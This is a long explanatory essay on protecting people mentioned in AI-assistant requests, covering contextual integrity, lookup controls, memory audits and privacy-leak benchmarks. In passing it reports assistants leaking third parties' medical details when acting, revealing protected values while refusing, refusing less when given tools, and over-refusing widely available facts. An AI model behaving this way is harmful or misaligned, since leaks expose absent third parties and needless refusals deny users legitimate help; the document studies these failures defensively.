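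Small models also know less about the world, which is a handicap when a clue depends on recognizing a reference, such as the one to a dancing shark. Further training on examples of the task (*fine-tuning*) may make up for some of this. Staab and colleagues suggest training one small model to guess and another to rewrite, and in *QuasiLeak-Bench* a fine-tuned model of 4 billion parameters did better than much larger ones at finding revealing clues about a message's sender. But a developer who wants to protect third parties would need training examples about them, which this work did not use.

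Another objection is that the answer may depend on the question's wording. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's guidance for researchers who use Insights. If a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small, so Anthropic recommends offering an answer such as "nothing notable". "Which person could someone identify from this text?" has the same flaw, because it assumes that someone is identifiable. Asking first whether anyone could be identified avoids this. Anthropic also withdrew all the results for one question in an Oxford study because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

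Developers can reduce this problem by fixing the prompt and the model version, and by testing both on examples with known answers before changing either. Tamkin and colleagues also set the auditor's *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.05. A low temperature makes repeated answers to one prompt more alike, but it doesn't stop two prompts with the same meaning from getting different answers. Asking for the list of people, the details and the estimate separately may help more, because a reviewer can then see which step changed.

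A third objection is that a model cannot determine the true candidate set, because it has no access to the ward's rota or to what the reader already knows. Staab and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem: a more capable guesser, or one with more background knowledge, might succeed where theirs fails. Defenders can reply that a rough estimate is often enough to distinguish nine candidates from 9,000, and that the difference between nine and twelve hardly matters. This seems right for descriptions that rest on public facts. For "the only nurse on the night shift", a judge can answer that a colleague could identify her and a stranger could not, without identifying her itself. It should not test this by trying to name her, since that could expose the identity it is meant to protect.

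Cost is the easiest objection to quantify. Staab and colleagues report that their most expensive version, which used GPT-4, cost less than $0.035 per comment per round, so three rounds on 100,000 comments would cost less than $10,500. Reading each text once with a small model is far cheaper. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that summarising 100,000 conversations with Claude 3 Haiku cost $45, assuming summaries of 100 tokens. At the same prices, a judge that wrote 500 tokens about the people in each conversation would have cost about $95. Even at these 2024 prices, that is not much for a company with 100,000 conversations to check. The delay may bother users more than the price, since the assistant has to wait for the judge's answer before it can safely act. An operator could use a small model to pick out messages that mention another person and send only those to a larger one, but the larger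 model would never check the messages that the small one missed.

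## The case for judging the use of information rather than the mention

Some people think a safeguard should assess how the information in a request would be used, because one that flags every mention of an identifiable person will flag ordinary requests for advice about a boss. A manager has little reason to care that an employee described her to an assistant to get help with a polite email, but she has good reason to care if her whole team learns about her illness or somebody uses it to push her out.

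### Contextual integrity

This view rests on *contextual integrity*, the theory that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting. Helen Nissenbaum introduced it in 2004. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she writes that there is "nothing wrong with sharing or gathering information about ourselves and others". She rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy, because people would then have to give it up in almost every useful exchange. Tenants who give a landlord details of their finances lose no privacy, since both sides expect it, but someone who tells others about a friend's troubled marriage violates the friend's privacy, even if the account is true.

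A norm of this kind can be written or unwritten, and it specifies five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information, such as a diagnosis or a salary
- the *transmission principle*, meaning the terms on which the information moves, such as "in confidence", "with her consent" or "required by law"

No one can say whether it is all right to share someone's diagnosis without knowing the other four parameters. Nissenbaum cites two large surveys she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which people paid attention to all five. When a description left some out, people could interpret it in different ways.

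A flow of information that breaks a norm can still be justified. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of the established norm, then compares it with the new practice, considering the interests of the people affected, wider values such as freedom of speech, and the purpose of the setting. In medicine, for example, patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers other people's health as well as their own. But protecting health can also justify telling public health officials about an infectious disease against the patient's wishes.

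### One illness, three requests

Suppose that a manager has told one of her staff, in confidence, that she is having chemotherapy. He could mention it to an assistant in any of these requests:

- "My manager is having chemotherapy. How can I support her when she's back next week?"
- "My manager is having chemotherapy. Write a message to her whole team about her absence."
- "My manager is having chemotherapy. Help me put together a file of evidence that she can't do her job."

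| | Support | Team message | File |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The manager | The manager | The manager |
| Sender | The user | The user | The user |
| Type of information | Her illness | Her illness | Her illness |
| Who gets the result | The user | Everyone on the team | Her boss or the personnel department |
| Terms | Stays within the confidence | Breaks it, unless she agreed | Breaks it, to her disadvantage |

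A typed detector will probably pass all three requests, since none contains a name. A language-model judge that considers only whether someone could identify the manager should give the same answer for all three, including the kind request and the hostile one, because each describes her in the same words.

The manager probably hoped for support when she told him about her chemotherapy. Whether the team message should mention it depends on whether she agreed to that, but the assistant can avoid the problem by writing that she will be away for a few weeks and that a colleague will cover for her. The file uses what she told him in confidence against her. The user may still have a legitimate complaint, and if she has missed three safety inspections, the assistant can help him document them and leave out the chemotherapy.

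The five parameters leave out how information is used. One employee might tell the personnel department about the illness so that it can arrange cover, and another might do so in the hope that it will replace her. The subject, sender, recipient and type of information are the same in both cases, and the terms may be too. Anupam Datta, who helped to formalise the theory, has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. Her reason is that a company can acquire data by buying the firm that holds it, even where rules would restrict or forbid a transfer between the two.

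All three requests also send the manager's diagnosis to the company that runs the assistant. It is unclear whether this breaks her confidence. It probably doesn't if using an assistant is like asking a discreet friend for advice, but it may if using one is more like telling a firm that keeps records.

### When one person's disclosure exposes another

The chemotherapy example is a case of interdependent privacy, since the manager's privacy depends on what her employee chooses to share. In 2013, Biczók and Chia wrote about data that belongs to several people at once. According to *IDP-Bench*, Humbert and colleagues (2019) distinguish two sources of risk. Some data is directly about several people, such as a group photo or a shared calendar entry. Other data is about one person but can be used to guess things about others, because relatives share genes and friends tend to resemble each other.

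The best-known case is Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used Facebook to collect data from people who had agreed to take a survey and from their friends, who had not agreed to anything.

Requests to assistants can expose people directly or by inference. "My manager is having chemotherapy" directly reveals the manager's treatment. "My sister has Huntington's disease" reveals the sister's diagnosis and, because the disease is inherited, also that one of her parents very probably carried the gene.

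One argument for judging use is that nearly everything that happens to a person involves somebody else. If everyone in a story had to agree before the user could tell it, hardly anyone could ask for advice about a marriage or a job. Requiring consent would also give a veto to people who have behaved badly. A nurse who gave a patient the wrong dose might well prefer that the patient's son did not complain, but complaints procedures exist partly so that he can complain anyway.

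The manager's absence from the conversation also complicates the case. The user can accept risks to his own privacy but not to hers. The assistant has only his account of what she wants, and he may not know or may misreport it. A sensible default is to keep a colleague's illness private unless the user says that she agreed to share it. This is a guess about what most people would want, and it will sometimes be wrong. Some managers would much prefer a single email to everybody, so that they don't have to explain their chemotherapy to each person.

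An occasional reminder might help users think for themselves about what they share about other people. *IDP-Bench* cites a study by Franz and Benlian (2022), which found that people may disclose less about others when they are more aware of the consequences.

### What people consider appropriate

If norms determine what is appropriate, developers need to know which norms people apply to chatbots. The closest evidence concerns users' own conversations rather than the third parties in them. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive.

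Each respondent judged 30 short scenarios in which someone else received their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details:

- who received the conversations
- where the recipient was based
- the purpose
- which conversations the recipient got
- whether the user had consented, or at least knew
- whether the conversations were anonymised
- whether personally identifying information had been removed

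Respondents rated the appropriateness of this sharing 37.6 out of 100 on average, so they disliked most of it. They found it more appropriate and were less concerned if they had consented or if the data was anonymous. The recipient and the purpose made no detectable difference. Sharing with an insurance company scored within a third of a point of sharing with a hospital, and advertising scored less than a point below improving the user's experience. The standard errors were about one point, so the survey would probably have detected a difference of four points.

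This fits poorly with contextual integrity, which implies that the recipient should matter a good deal. It also gives some support to typed detectors, since respondents cared about removing identifying information. However, the scenarios stated that the information was gone, so respondents did not have to consider how much a description like "the only woman on the board" would still reveal.

Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to the sharing no matter who receives the data, or that the survey's categories were not the ones that matter to users. After a dozen similar scenarios, respondents may also have skimmed for reassuring words such as "anonymized". The earlier surveys by Martin and Nissenbaum support the opposite conclusion, although they were not about chatbots.

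The bigger limitation is that every scenario concerns what happens to a user's chats after the user has written them. None covers whether a user may put a colleague's diagnosis in a group email. The survey comes closest to third parties in a category for conversations about "your social life and personal relationships". Sharing these scored 1.5 points lower than sharing all conversations, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.07). Asking people how they would feel about a colleague describing them to an assistant would be more informative and not very expensive.

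Respondents' average willingness to let chatbots read their email in exchange for more personal answers was also low, at 16.6 out of 100. They were presumably thinking of their own privacy, but an inbox contains mostly other people's messages, so their reluctance also protects the senders.

### What developers have written down

OpenAI's public rules for its models have moved towards judging use. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI committed to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI". Read literally, this covers people who interact with AI, which excludes the manager.

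OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Under its section "Consider context carefully", models should use context and memory in proportion and respect privacy and the user's control, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one example that does protect a third party. The user's friend Leo recently stopped drinking, and ChatGPT writes a birthday invitation to ramen and mini-golf that doesn't mention his sobriety. This fits contextual integrity well, because the model can use the information to avoid suggesting a bar without passing it on to the guests. In another example, the user has told ChatGPT she is pregnant and later wants to ask colleagues to change restaurants.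 The email should mention only dietary restrictions. The message to the manager's team could work in the same way.

These are easy cases, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model how to handle difficult decisions. Leo's invitation seems open to that criticism, since few people would announce a friend's sobriety on an invitation. The file about the manager is harder because the user wants the illness in it.

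Written rules also describe only how a model is meant to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not fully reflect the new version of its guidelines. Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), notes that some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it. An operator should therefore test how a model handles a third party's information in real tasks, because a model that answers questions about privacy correctly may still leak information when it carries out an instruction.

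### Conflicting norms

Even a model that followed its rules perfectly would need to know which norm applies. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the legal scholar Diamantis argues that the theory often can't determine which one does. A court applying it must weigh freedom, security, efficiency and other values, but the theory doesn't rank them. It also doesn't determine what the setting is. Supporters of the theory have compared Google to a public library, which makes its users researchers, but Google could call them customers, or a product that it sells to advertisers.

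Assistants have the same problem. The man who writes about his manager's chemotherapy could be confiding in something like a friend, looking up medical information or using office software. These activities have different norms, and if his employer provides the assistant, the manager's boss may be able to read the chat.

Diamantis also warns that data practices that survive a court challenge can eventually become socially accepted. If millions of people paste their colleagues' medical details into chatbots, the habit will become normal and will be hard to criticize using a theory that starts from existing norms.

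Nissenbaum accepts that established norms may favour the powerful. She hopes that comparing interests and values will expose this, which is reasonable but may not work. A more practical reply, for assistants, is that Diamantis is concerned with lawsuits between companies and individuals, in which a judge has to choose a winner. An assistant drafting a message has easier options, such as leaving out the diagnosis or asking whether the manager agreed to share it. Removing the word "chemotherapy" from the team message resolves most of the conflict over it. Diamantis also does not claim that other theories of privacy would do better.

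### False purposes

Users can lie about why they want something. A man who hopes to get rid of his manager can say that he wants to support her, ask how chemotherapy affects memory and concentration, and copy the answer into his file. Adding use to the theory as a sixth parameter makes it more complete, but it also makes a safeguard depend on the user's purpose, which is the easiest fact for a user to misstate.

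Defenders can reply that the assistant should judge what its answer would make possible and give the stated purpose less weight. General information about side effects is in any hospital leaflet, so the lie gains him very little. A dated list of the manager's mistakes, set beside her treatment dates, is a file against her whatever purpose he states. Some requests will still fall in between, and a persistent liar will sometimes get what he wants. A safeguard that ignored purpose wouldn't stop him either, unless it also refused to help people who really want to support their managers.

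### Harmless requests that accumulate

Judging requests one at a time misses what they reveal together. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, in which a priest says that the first person who confessed to him admitted to a murder. At a party, a man greets the priest and mentions that he was the first person to confess to him. A guest who has heard both remarks knows who the murderer is, although the priest never named anyone.

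A chat log can combine harmless requests into a sensitive record. Suppose a user asks in January how to support his manager, in March how to cover for her Thursday hospital appointments, and in May how to deal with a client she upset. Stored together under his name, these requests form a record of an identifiable woman's illness and performance at work, which nobody set out to compile. Such records can leak. Tran and colleagues note that in December 2024 a chatbot provider called WotNot exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs through an unprotected cloud system.

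Defenders of contextual integrity can treat the log as a separate flow of information, with its own recipients and terms. A norm that allows a man to ask for advice about his manager doesn't automatically allow an analyst to read five months of his requests. On that basis, an operator could delete logs early, limit what the assistant remembers about third parties, or remove identifying details before anyone reads the logs. This is a good answer, but removing identifying details requires a program that can find the people in a log, including those who appear only as "my manager".

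## The case for controlling lookups in connected tools and data

Supporters of controlling lookups think an operator can avoid much of the work of finding people in logs. "My manager" doesn't identify anyone until something links it to a staff record, so they would put the safeguard where the assistant searches the web, opens a mailbox or queries a database.

An assistant needs the ward's rota to identify the nurse on the night shift, so the hospital can control who may query the rota, and for what, without having to judge every sentence its staff type about nurses. A query is also easier to judge than a description, because it specifies a user, a data source and a search term.

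### One request, four setups

Suppose the man whose manager, Priya Shah, is having chemotherapy types "Draft a note to my manager about her leave." How much the assistant knows about her depends on which tools and data it can access.

Without tools, the assistant can infer from the message that the user's manager is a woman who has taken or will take some leave. It can't identify her, but it can still write a good note with a gap for her name.

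An assistant that remembers earlier chats may know much more about the person described. If the user wrote in January that "Priya, my manager, is having chemotherapy", the assistant can name her and guess why she is away when the user later mentions "my manager". Retrieving an old chat is a lookup too, since it turns a description into a named person. It can also identify the wrong person if the user has changed jobs since January.

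With a staff directory, the assistant can open the user's entry, read the "reports to" field and open the entry it points to. That leaves one candidate, Priya Shah, and her entry also gives her job title, email address and office. The directory probably doesn't include the reason for her leave.

With access to the directory, mail and calendar, the assistant can search for her by name. A search for "Priya leave" might return the dates of her leave, the name of the colleague covering for her, a message about her phased return to work and an entry for an oncology clinic in a calendar she shares with her team.

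| Setup | What the assistant can learn about the manager | What the note needs |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | She is a woman and has leave | Nothing more, if the user adds her name |
| Memory of earlier chats | First name, chemotherapy | First name |
| Staff directory | Full name, job, email address, office | Name and email address |
| Directory, mail and calendar | All of that, plus leave dates, cover and clinic appointments | Leave dates, perhaps the cover |

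Identifying the manager does no harm here, because the user already knows who she is and probably wants the assistant to fill in her address. The risk comes from the next query, which uses her name to find her medical appointments.

A user who asks "Who made the anonymous complaint about me?" doesn't know who the complainant is, the complainant has good reason to stay anonymous, and the name itself is the harmful information. An assistant that can search enough calendars might identify the complainant from who met the personnel department the day before. A control that treats all staff lookups alike will either annoy people who want to write to their managers or expose people who complain about their colleagues. A better rule would depend on whether the user already knows the person and what other information the lookup returns with the name.

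### How other people get into an assistant's data

People who never use an assistant can still end up in its data. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies and identified five routes by which an assistant built for one user comes to involve others:

- Several people use the same assistant, account or conversation.
- One person's assistant writes to, negotiates with or gathers information from other people.
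- Separate users' data passes through a common system, such as a cache or a database.
- A user's mail, messages, calendar or files contain details about other people.
- A microphone or camera picks up people nearby.

Information about Priya reaches the assistant through the user's mail and calendar, and lookup controls suit this route best. They don't help when a microphone records a colleague, because the colleague's words reach the assistant without a query.

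Researchers have paid fairly little attention to the mail-and-calendar route. A review by Chen and colleagues coded 123 instances of people's involvement, and only eight concerned people whose information was in somebody else's data. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study. In practice, an assistant probably gets access to other people's details every time somebody connects a mailbox. Of the 118 risks the review identified across all five routes, only 32 had a response that researchers had implemented or tested, and another 70 had only proposed responses.

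### What connected assistants pass on

One test in *Capable but Careless* (2026) shows how a request can harm a third party it doesn't mention. The user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to filter a shared Saturday schedule so that Sam, a member of the household, could plan the driving. The calendar listed a dog groomer, two shopping errands and Maya's egg retrieval at a fertility clinic. The assistant sent Sam a message that revealed Maya's appointment. A detector or judge that checked only the user's request could not have protected Maya, because she appeared only in the calendar.

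In *PrivacyLens*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) measured leaks of this kind in models that are now old. They collected 493 situations in which sharing something would break a privacy norm, drawing on American regulations, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from paid participants. GPT-4 turned each situation into a short story, then into a simulated record of an assistant using tools such as mail, a calendar and notes. The record stopped just before the final step, such as sending an email. Each model then had to say whether sharing the information was acceptable and, separately, write the final step.

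GPT-4 answered 97.57% of these questions correctly but leaked the information in 26.37% of cases when it acted. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 99.80% correctly and leaked in 38.34% of cases. Adding an instruction to preserve privacy reduced GPT-4's leak rate only to 24.54%.

Shao and colleagues designed their test cases to elicit leaks, so the rates don't show how often assistants leak information in ordinary use. The rates also count leaks about users together with leaks about other people. In one example, an assistant helping John, the user, write to his manager might reveal that John is looking for another job.

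A newer test has more office data and some newer models. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CI-Work*, created 125 workplace tasks in which an assistant searches simulated mail, chats, calendars and meeting records, then writes to somebody. Each task normally involved four items that the recipient needed and four that the recipient shouldn't see. These are the results for four of the nine models:

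| Model | Tasks with at least one leak | Needed items delivered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest leaks partly because it left out almost half of what the recipient needed. Fu and colleagues found a moderate correlation between delivering more of the needed information and leaking more. Messages to superiors, like the note to Priya, were also riskier than messages to junior staff. GPT-5 leaked something in 36% of tasks that involved writing to a superior, compared with 24% for junior staff.

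The sensitive items included business secrets, such as the lowest price a company would accept in a negotiation, so these rates aren't specific to information about third parties. GPT-5.2 both generated the test data and judged the results, and its judgments matched human labels 83% to 91% of the time. Even GPT-5 is more than a year old, and current models may do better.

Both studies count a leak when the assistant passes on something it has already retrieved. This supports controlling retrieval, because an assistant can't email Sam about an appointment it never retrieved. But the figures don't measure how well such a control would work. To help with the note to Priya, the control would have to let through her leave dates and hold back the clinic, and the models were bad at this kind of sorting.

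### Memory as a data source

Many assistants have memory switched on by default, whereas users have to choose to connect a mailbox. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two users with about 83 personal details each, worked the details into ordinary chats and then tried to retrieve them.

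The assistants stored many details without being asked to. When Jarin and colleagues deleted the chat history but left the separate memory store on, they could still show that ChatGPT had kept 80.7% of the details and Claude 31.3%, with the others in between. The memory pages showed users only part of what was stored. Asking about specific details revealed, on average, 21.2 percentage points more of the details, and Gemini's and Copilot's pages showed nothing after ordinary chats.

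Deletion helped but didn't always work. The researchers deleted both the chats and the stored memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. Direct questions still retrieved details from ordinary chats 26.7% of the time with ChatGPT, 0.6% with Claude and never with Gemini, although more manipulative prompts retrieved a few details from Gemini.

Gemini could also send email on its own. In a separate test, it put 59 of the details into an email at least once, even though they weren't in the current chat. The overall leak rate was 31.9%.

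The audit measured what assistants kept about the account holder and gives no rate for third parties. However, some of the account holder's details were also about other people. Gemini's emails included family members' names and a mother's maiden name.

The individual figures are shaky because they come from only two invented users. For example, direct questions to Copilot after deletion recovered the details 23.8% of the time when they had come up in ordinary chats, but 1.9% when the user had pasted them in with phrases such as "remember this". It is hard to see why deletion would work so much better on pasted text. The general finding is still a problem for an operator that limits directory queries but lets the model read everything in memory, because Priya's diagnosis may be easier to find in an old chat than in any company system.

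### Why refusals are not enough

Models seem to refuse less when they have tools, so an operator who trains a model to refuse improper lookups may not be able to leave the decision to it.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in conversation and with tools that could carry them out. Refusal rates fell in all eight with tools, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of the requests in conversation but only 9.6% when it had tools and an instruction to use them. Gemma-4-12B had the smallest fall, from 93.5% to 78.0%.

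Much of the drop in refusals happened before anyone told the models to act. Llama-3.1-8B refused 55.1% of the requests when it could see the tools but was told to reply in words. The models still recognised harm, since the researchers could detect from their internal activity which requests were harmful. But with tools, a request had to register as considerably more harmful before a model refused it.

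These figures cover harmful requests in general, so they don't measure how often a model would refuse to track down an anonymous complainant. All eight models are fairly small (8 to 70 billion parameters), though Rodríguez and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar gap in frontier models.

A refusal can also reveal the data it is meant to protect. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, tested nine model configurations on trade documents with protected fields for the exporter, the producer and the consignee, who receives the goods. In 895 trials, they used an adversarial prompt to try to extract a protected value that the model had already received. The model revealed the value in 52 trials, and in 27 of those it quoted the value while refusing. The equivalent for Priya would be "I'm sorry, but I can't discuss her oncology appointment," which a test that counted refusals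 would score as a success.

Lee and Lee also tried to stop the protected values from reaching the model at all. With a written instruction to the model, the values still reached it in all 105 cases. Restricting which tools the model could see also failed in all 105, because the permitted tool still returned the whole document. A program that removed the protected fields from each result kept the values from the model in every case. In further tests, live models completed 219 of 220 legitimate tasks both with and without this filter.

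The filter failed in all 7 cases where a protected value could be detected outside the named fields. This is a serious problem for email. A directory may have an absence field that a program can blank out, but an email about Priya's treatment has no "treatment" field. To remove this information, the operator needs something that reads text and recognises who it is about, which lookup controls were supposed to make unnecessary. The study concerned the parties to a shipment, in documents much tidier than most inboxes.

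### How the law treats the means of identification

Under European law, whether a person is identifiable also depends on what the holder of the data can do with it. *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in September 2025, concerned comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, replaced the commenters' names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the commenters about Deloitte.

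The court held that coded data is personal data for a holder only if that holder has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. But the SRB could identify the commenters, and its duty to tell them who would receive their data depended on its own position when it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them.

The case was about people who wrote comments, but its reasoning seems to carry over to people mentioned in them. A contractor that receives chats about "my manager" without the users' names may be unable to identify the managers, while the employer can identify them from the staff directory. If the employer connects that directory to an assistant, whoever controls the assistant may gain the same ability. A description that was arguably anonymous in their hands could then become personal data, even though its wording is the same. The contractor's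 inability to identify anyone also wouldn't release the employer from its own duties.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding this kind of test, which depends on who holds the data, to the definition of personal data. The Council wants to keep the existing definition. That definition and the court's interpretation of it still apply unless the EU adopts a change.

### What an operator can control

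The simplest control is to give the assistant less data. For the note to Priya, the directory could return a name and an email address, and the calendar could return dates of absence without the titles of appointments. Many companies let the assistant see whatever the user can see. This stops the user from reading personnel files through the assistant, but the protection is limited because he may have access to thousands of old messages that he would never have read, and an assistant can search them all in seconds.

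An operator can also require the user's confirmation before a lookup, with a prompt such as "Search your mail for messages about Priya's leave?" This catches accidents and misunderstandings, but the interests at stake are often somebody else's. A man who wants to know who complained about him will click "yes". If confirmations are frequent, people also approve them without reading. Lee and Lee similarly note that approval becomes a formality when staff have to approve a growing number of changes to data-sharing rules. Confirmation is probably best kept for unusual lookups rather than routine ones such as finding the user's own manager.

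A third control is to review each tool call before it runs. A program with fixed rules or a second language model can compare the query with the original request. For example, a query for the current user's manager fits a request to write to her, but a search for "Priya oncology" doesn't fit a request for a short note about leave. In Lee and Lee's test setup, checking fixed rules added about 20 milliseconds per call, or one second over a plan with 50 steps. A language model would take longer but could handle requests that nobody had written a rule for.

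Reviewing calls one at a time, like reviewing requests one at a time, can miss a combination that identifies someone, because each step might be acceptable alone. To find the complainant, an assistant could list the personnel department's meetings on Tuesday, check which of the user's colleagues were busy at those times and compare the two lists. Lee and Lee acknowledge that their design doesn't address combinations of permitted actions, and they suspect that this threat matters most. A reviewer would need to see the whole sequence of queries and the request that started it.

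A model may still guess an answer after a control blocks its query. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested this with unanswerable questions and a search tool that could refuse. For Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the tool's refusal raised the average rate at which they declined to answer from 24.4% to 83.7%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, it raised the rate only from 1.4% to 3.2%. The questions didn't concern private individuals, but a model that guesses after a blocked staff search could accuse the wrong colleague. Besides blocking the query, the operator should check the answer for names that no permitted result supports.

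Blocking too much also makes an assistant less useful. *ToolSmith* (2026) reports that GPT-5 declined to identify people in photographs or give researchers' affiliations, even when the answer was a widely available fact about a public figure. As a result, it scored below much smaller models on some benchmarks. These refusals came from the model rather than from a control on its tools, but both kinds of refusal would be equally frustrating to a user who wants to know where a professor works.

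### What lookup controls leave exposed

The strongest objection is that the text remains. "My manager, the only woman on the board, was off sick after the March fire" is still in the chat log, and anyone who gets a copy can search for the fire in their own browser. The operator's controls apply only to its own assistant. Defenders can reply that a control still prevents that assistant from automatically identifying thousands of people in a log. That helps, but it does little to protect a manager whose colleague reads the log, and an outsider could use a different assistant. So operators still need to delete or de-identify stored text, and the memory audit suggests that even deletion needs testing.

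Models can also identify some people without a lookup. If a user describes the former president of a named university, the model may produce the name from its training data, so there is no query to block. This mostly affects public figures and people who have been in the news, and could include someone who made the headlines once, such as a driver in a widely reported crash. A night nurse is unlikely to be identified this way. A model may also infer a town, an age or an employer from the text alone, which leaves fewer possible matches before anyone runs a search.

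## What can be inferred about people from text without names

There is good evidence that a language model can infer a town, an age or a job from text that never states it. Most of that evidence concerns the person who wrote the text. There is less evidence about the people a writer describes, such as a manager or a nurse, and the results depend heavily on the kind of text.

### The Reddit test

Most later work builds on a test in *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). The same group later built the guess-and-rewrite loop. For the test, the researchers read 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and labelled eight attributes of the writers: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They also rated how certain they were of each label and how hard it had been to work out. They could see which forum a comment came from and could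 use a search engine for the hardest labels, while the models got only the comments.

Nine models each read a user's comments and gave three ranked guesses per attribute. An age counted as correct if it was within five years. For free-text answers such as locations, a program compared the wording, GPT-4 judged the remaining mismatches, and a person checked whatever still didn't match. "Ohio" for someone in Cleveland counted as less precise rather than correct.

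GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct for 85.5% of the 1,066 labels that the researchers were reasonably certain of, and one of its three guesses was correct for 95.2%.

| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
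| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

GPT-4's score of 85.5% is its success rate when the text contains a clue that a careful human could also use. The researchers found usable evidence for about a quarter of the 4,160 attributes (eight for each of 520 users). They also chose the forums because people there were likely to reveal personal details. A "correct" answer is one that matched a human reader's, since nobody checked the answers with the Reddit users. When two of the researchers labelled the same profiles, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels.

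The speed of these inferences matters as much as their accuracy. Staab and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 made them 240 times faster than a person and at a hundredth of the cost, so someone could profile thousands of users who would never have been worth a human investigator's time.

Deleting the obvious details helped only partly. A commercial Microsoft tool removed names, places, organisations, dates, ages and words for types of people, such as "husband", from the comments. GPT-4's accuracy on location then fell from about 86% to about 55%. The tool worked well on facts that users had stated outright but badly on those they had only implied. Across the attributes it covered, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest labels but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest, though the result for the hardest labels is rough because there were few of them.

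### From a clue to an attribute

One of the examples is a comment about a nasty intersection on the writer's commute, where the writer always gets stuck waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4 answered that the writer was from Melbourne. In outline, the inference has four steps:

1. Find the unusual detail. Most commutes have a bad intersection, but few have a hook turn.
2. Recall where it occurs. A hook turn is a right turn from the left-hand lane, and Melbourne is known for them.
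3. Connect the place to the person. The turn is on the writer's commute, so the writer travels there regularly and isn't describing a holiday.
4. Consider the alternatives. Other places have hook turns too, so Melbourne is the most probable answer and not a certain one.

Other clues require arithmetic, like the comment about the first iPhone, and some require knowledge of institutions. For example, someone who had to do "RS" in Switzerland before university is probably a man, because RS is the army's recruit school and only men have to attend.

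The same steps work for a third party if the clue is about them, as with the ex who saw the left shark. But a model can also learn about a user from their slang, spelling and phrasing, which reveal nothing about a third party unless the user pastes in that person's messages. A request therefore usually contains fewer clues about third parties than about the user.

### From attributes to a name

A model can infer several things about a person without identifying them. Suppose it infers that the manager is a woman in her forties who works as a hospital pharmacist in a city of five million. If one in 2,500 of the city's 350,000 women in their forties is a hospital pharmacist (invented but plausible numbers), the candidate set has 140 people, far above the threshold of five that Krčo and colleagues use. A further detail, such as being off sick after the March fire, could easily reduce the set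 to that threshold.

Errors multiply as well. If GPT-4's mistakes on different attributes were independent, the chance of getting location, sex, age and occupation all right would be

0.862 × 0.978 × 0.783 × 0.716 ≈ 0.47

So more than half the time, the candidate set would be wrong somewhere and might not contain the right person at all. (The mistakes are probably not quite independent, but this gives the rough size of the problem.)

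Staab and colleagues cite an older finding that location, gender and date of birth single out about half of Americans, and they suggest that someone could match inferred attributes against voter records. This is a reasonable worry, but they tested only the inference, not the matching. An age correct to within five years leaves about 3,650 possible dates of birth.

Testing whether two texts come from the same person gets closer to naming them, because if one text has a name on it, a match also names the person behind the other. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gave models pairs of podcast transcripts and asked how likely it was that the speaker was the same. For transcripts from different episodes, GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B had error rates of 25% to 29% at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common, compared with 50% for random guessing.

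The words alone reveal something about who is speaking. But anyone who used the same threshold to look for one speaker among 10,000 would get at least 2,500 false matches. Cutting the anonymous transcript to 50 words also reduced the best models' performance most, so people who write short requests may be somewhat harder to identify. These results don't apply directly to third parties, because requests usually don't include their own words.

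### Invented profiles and newer models

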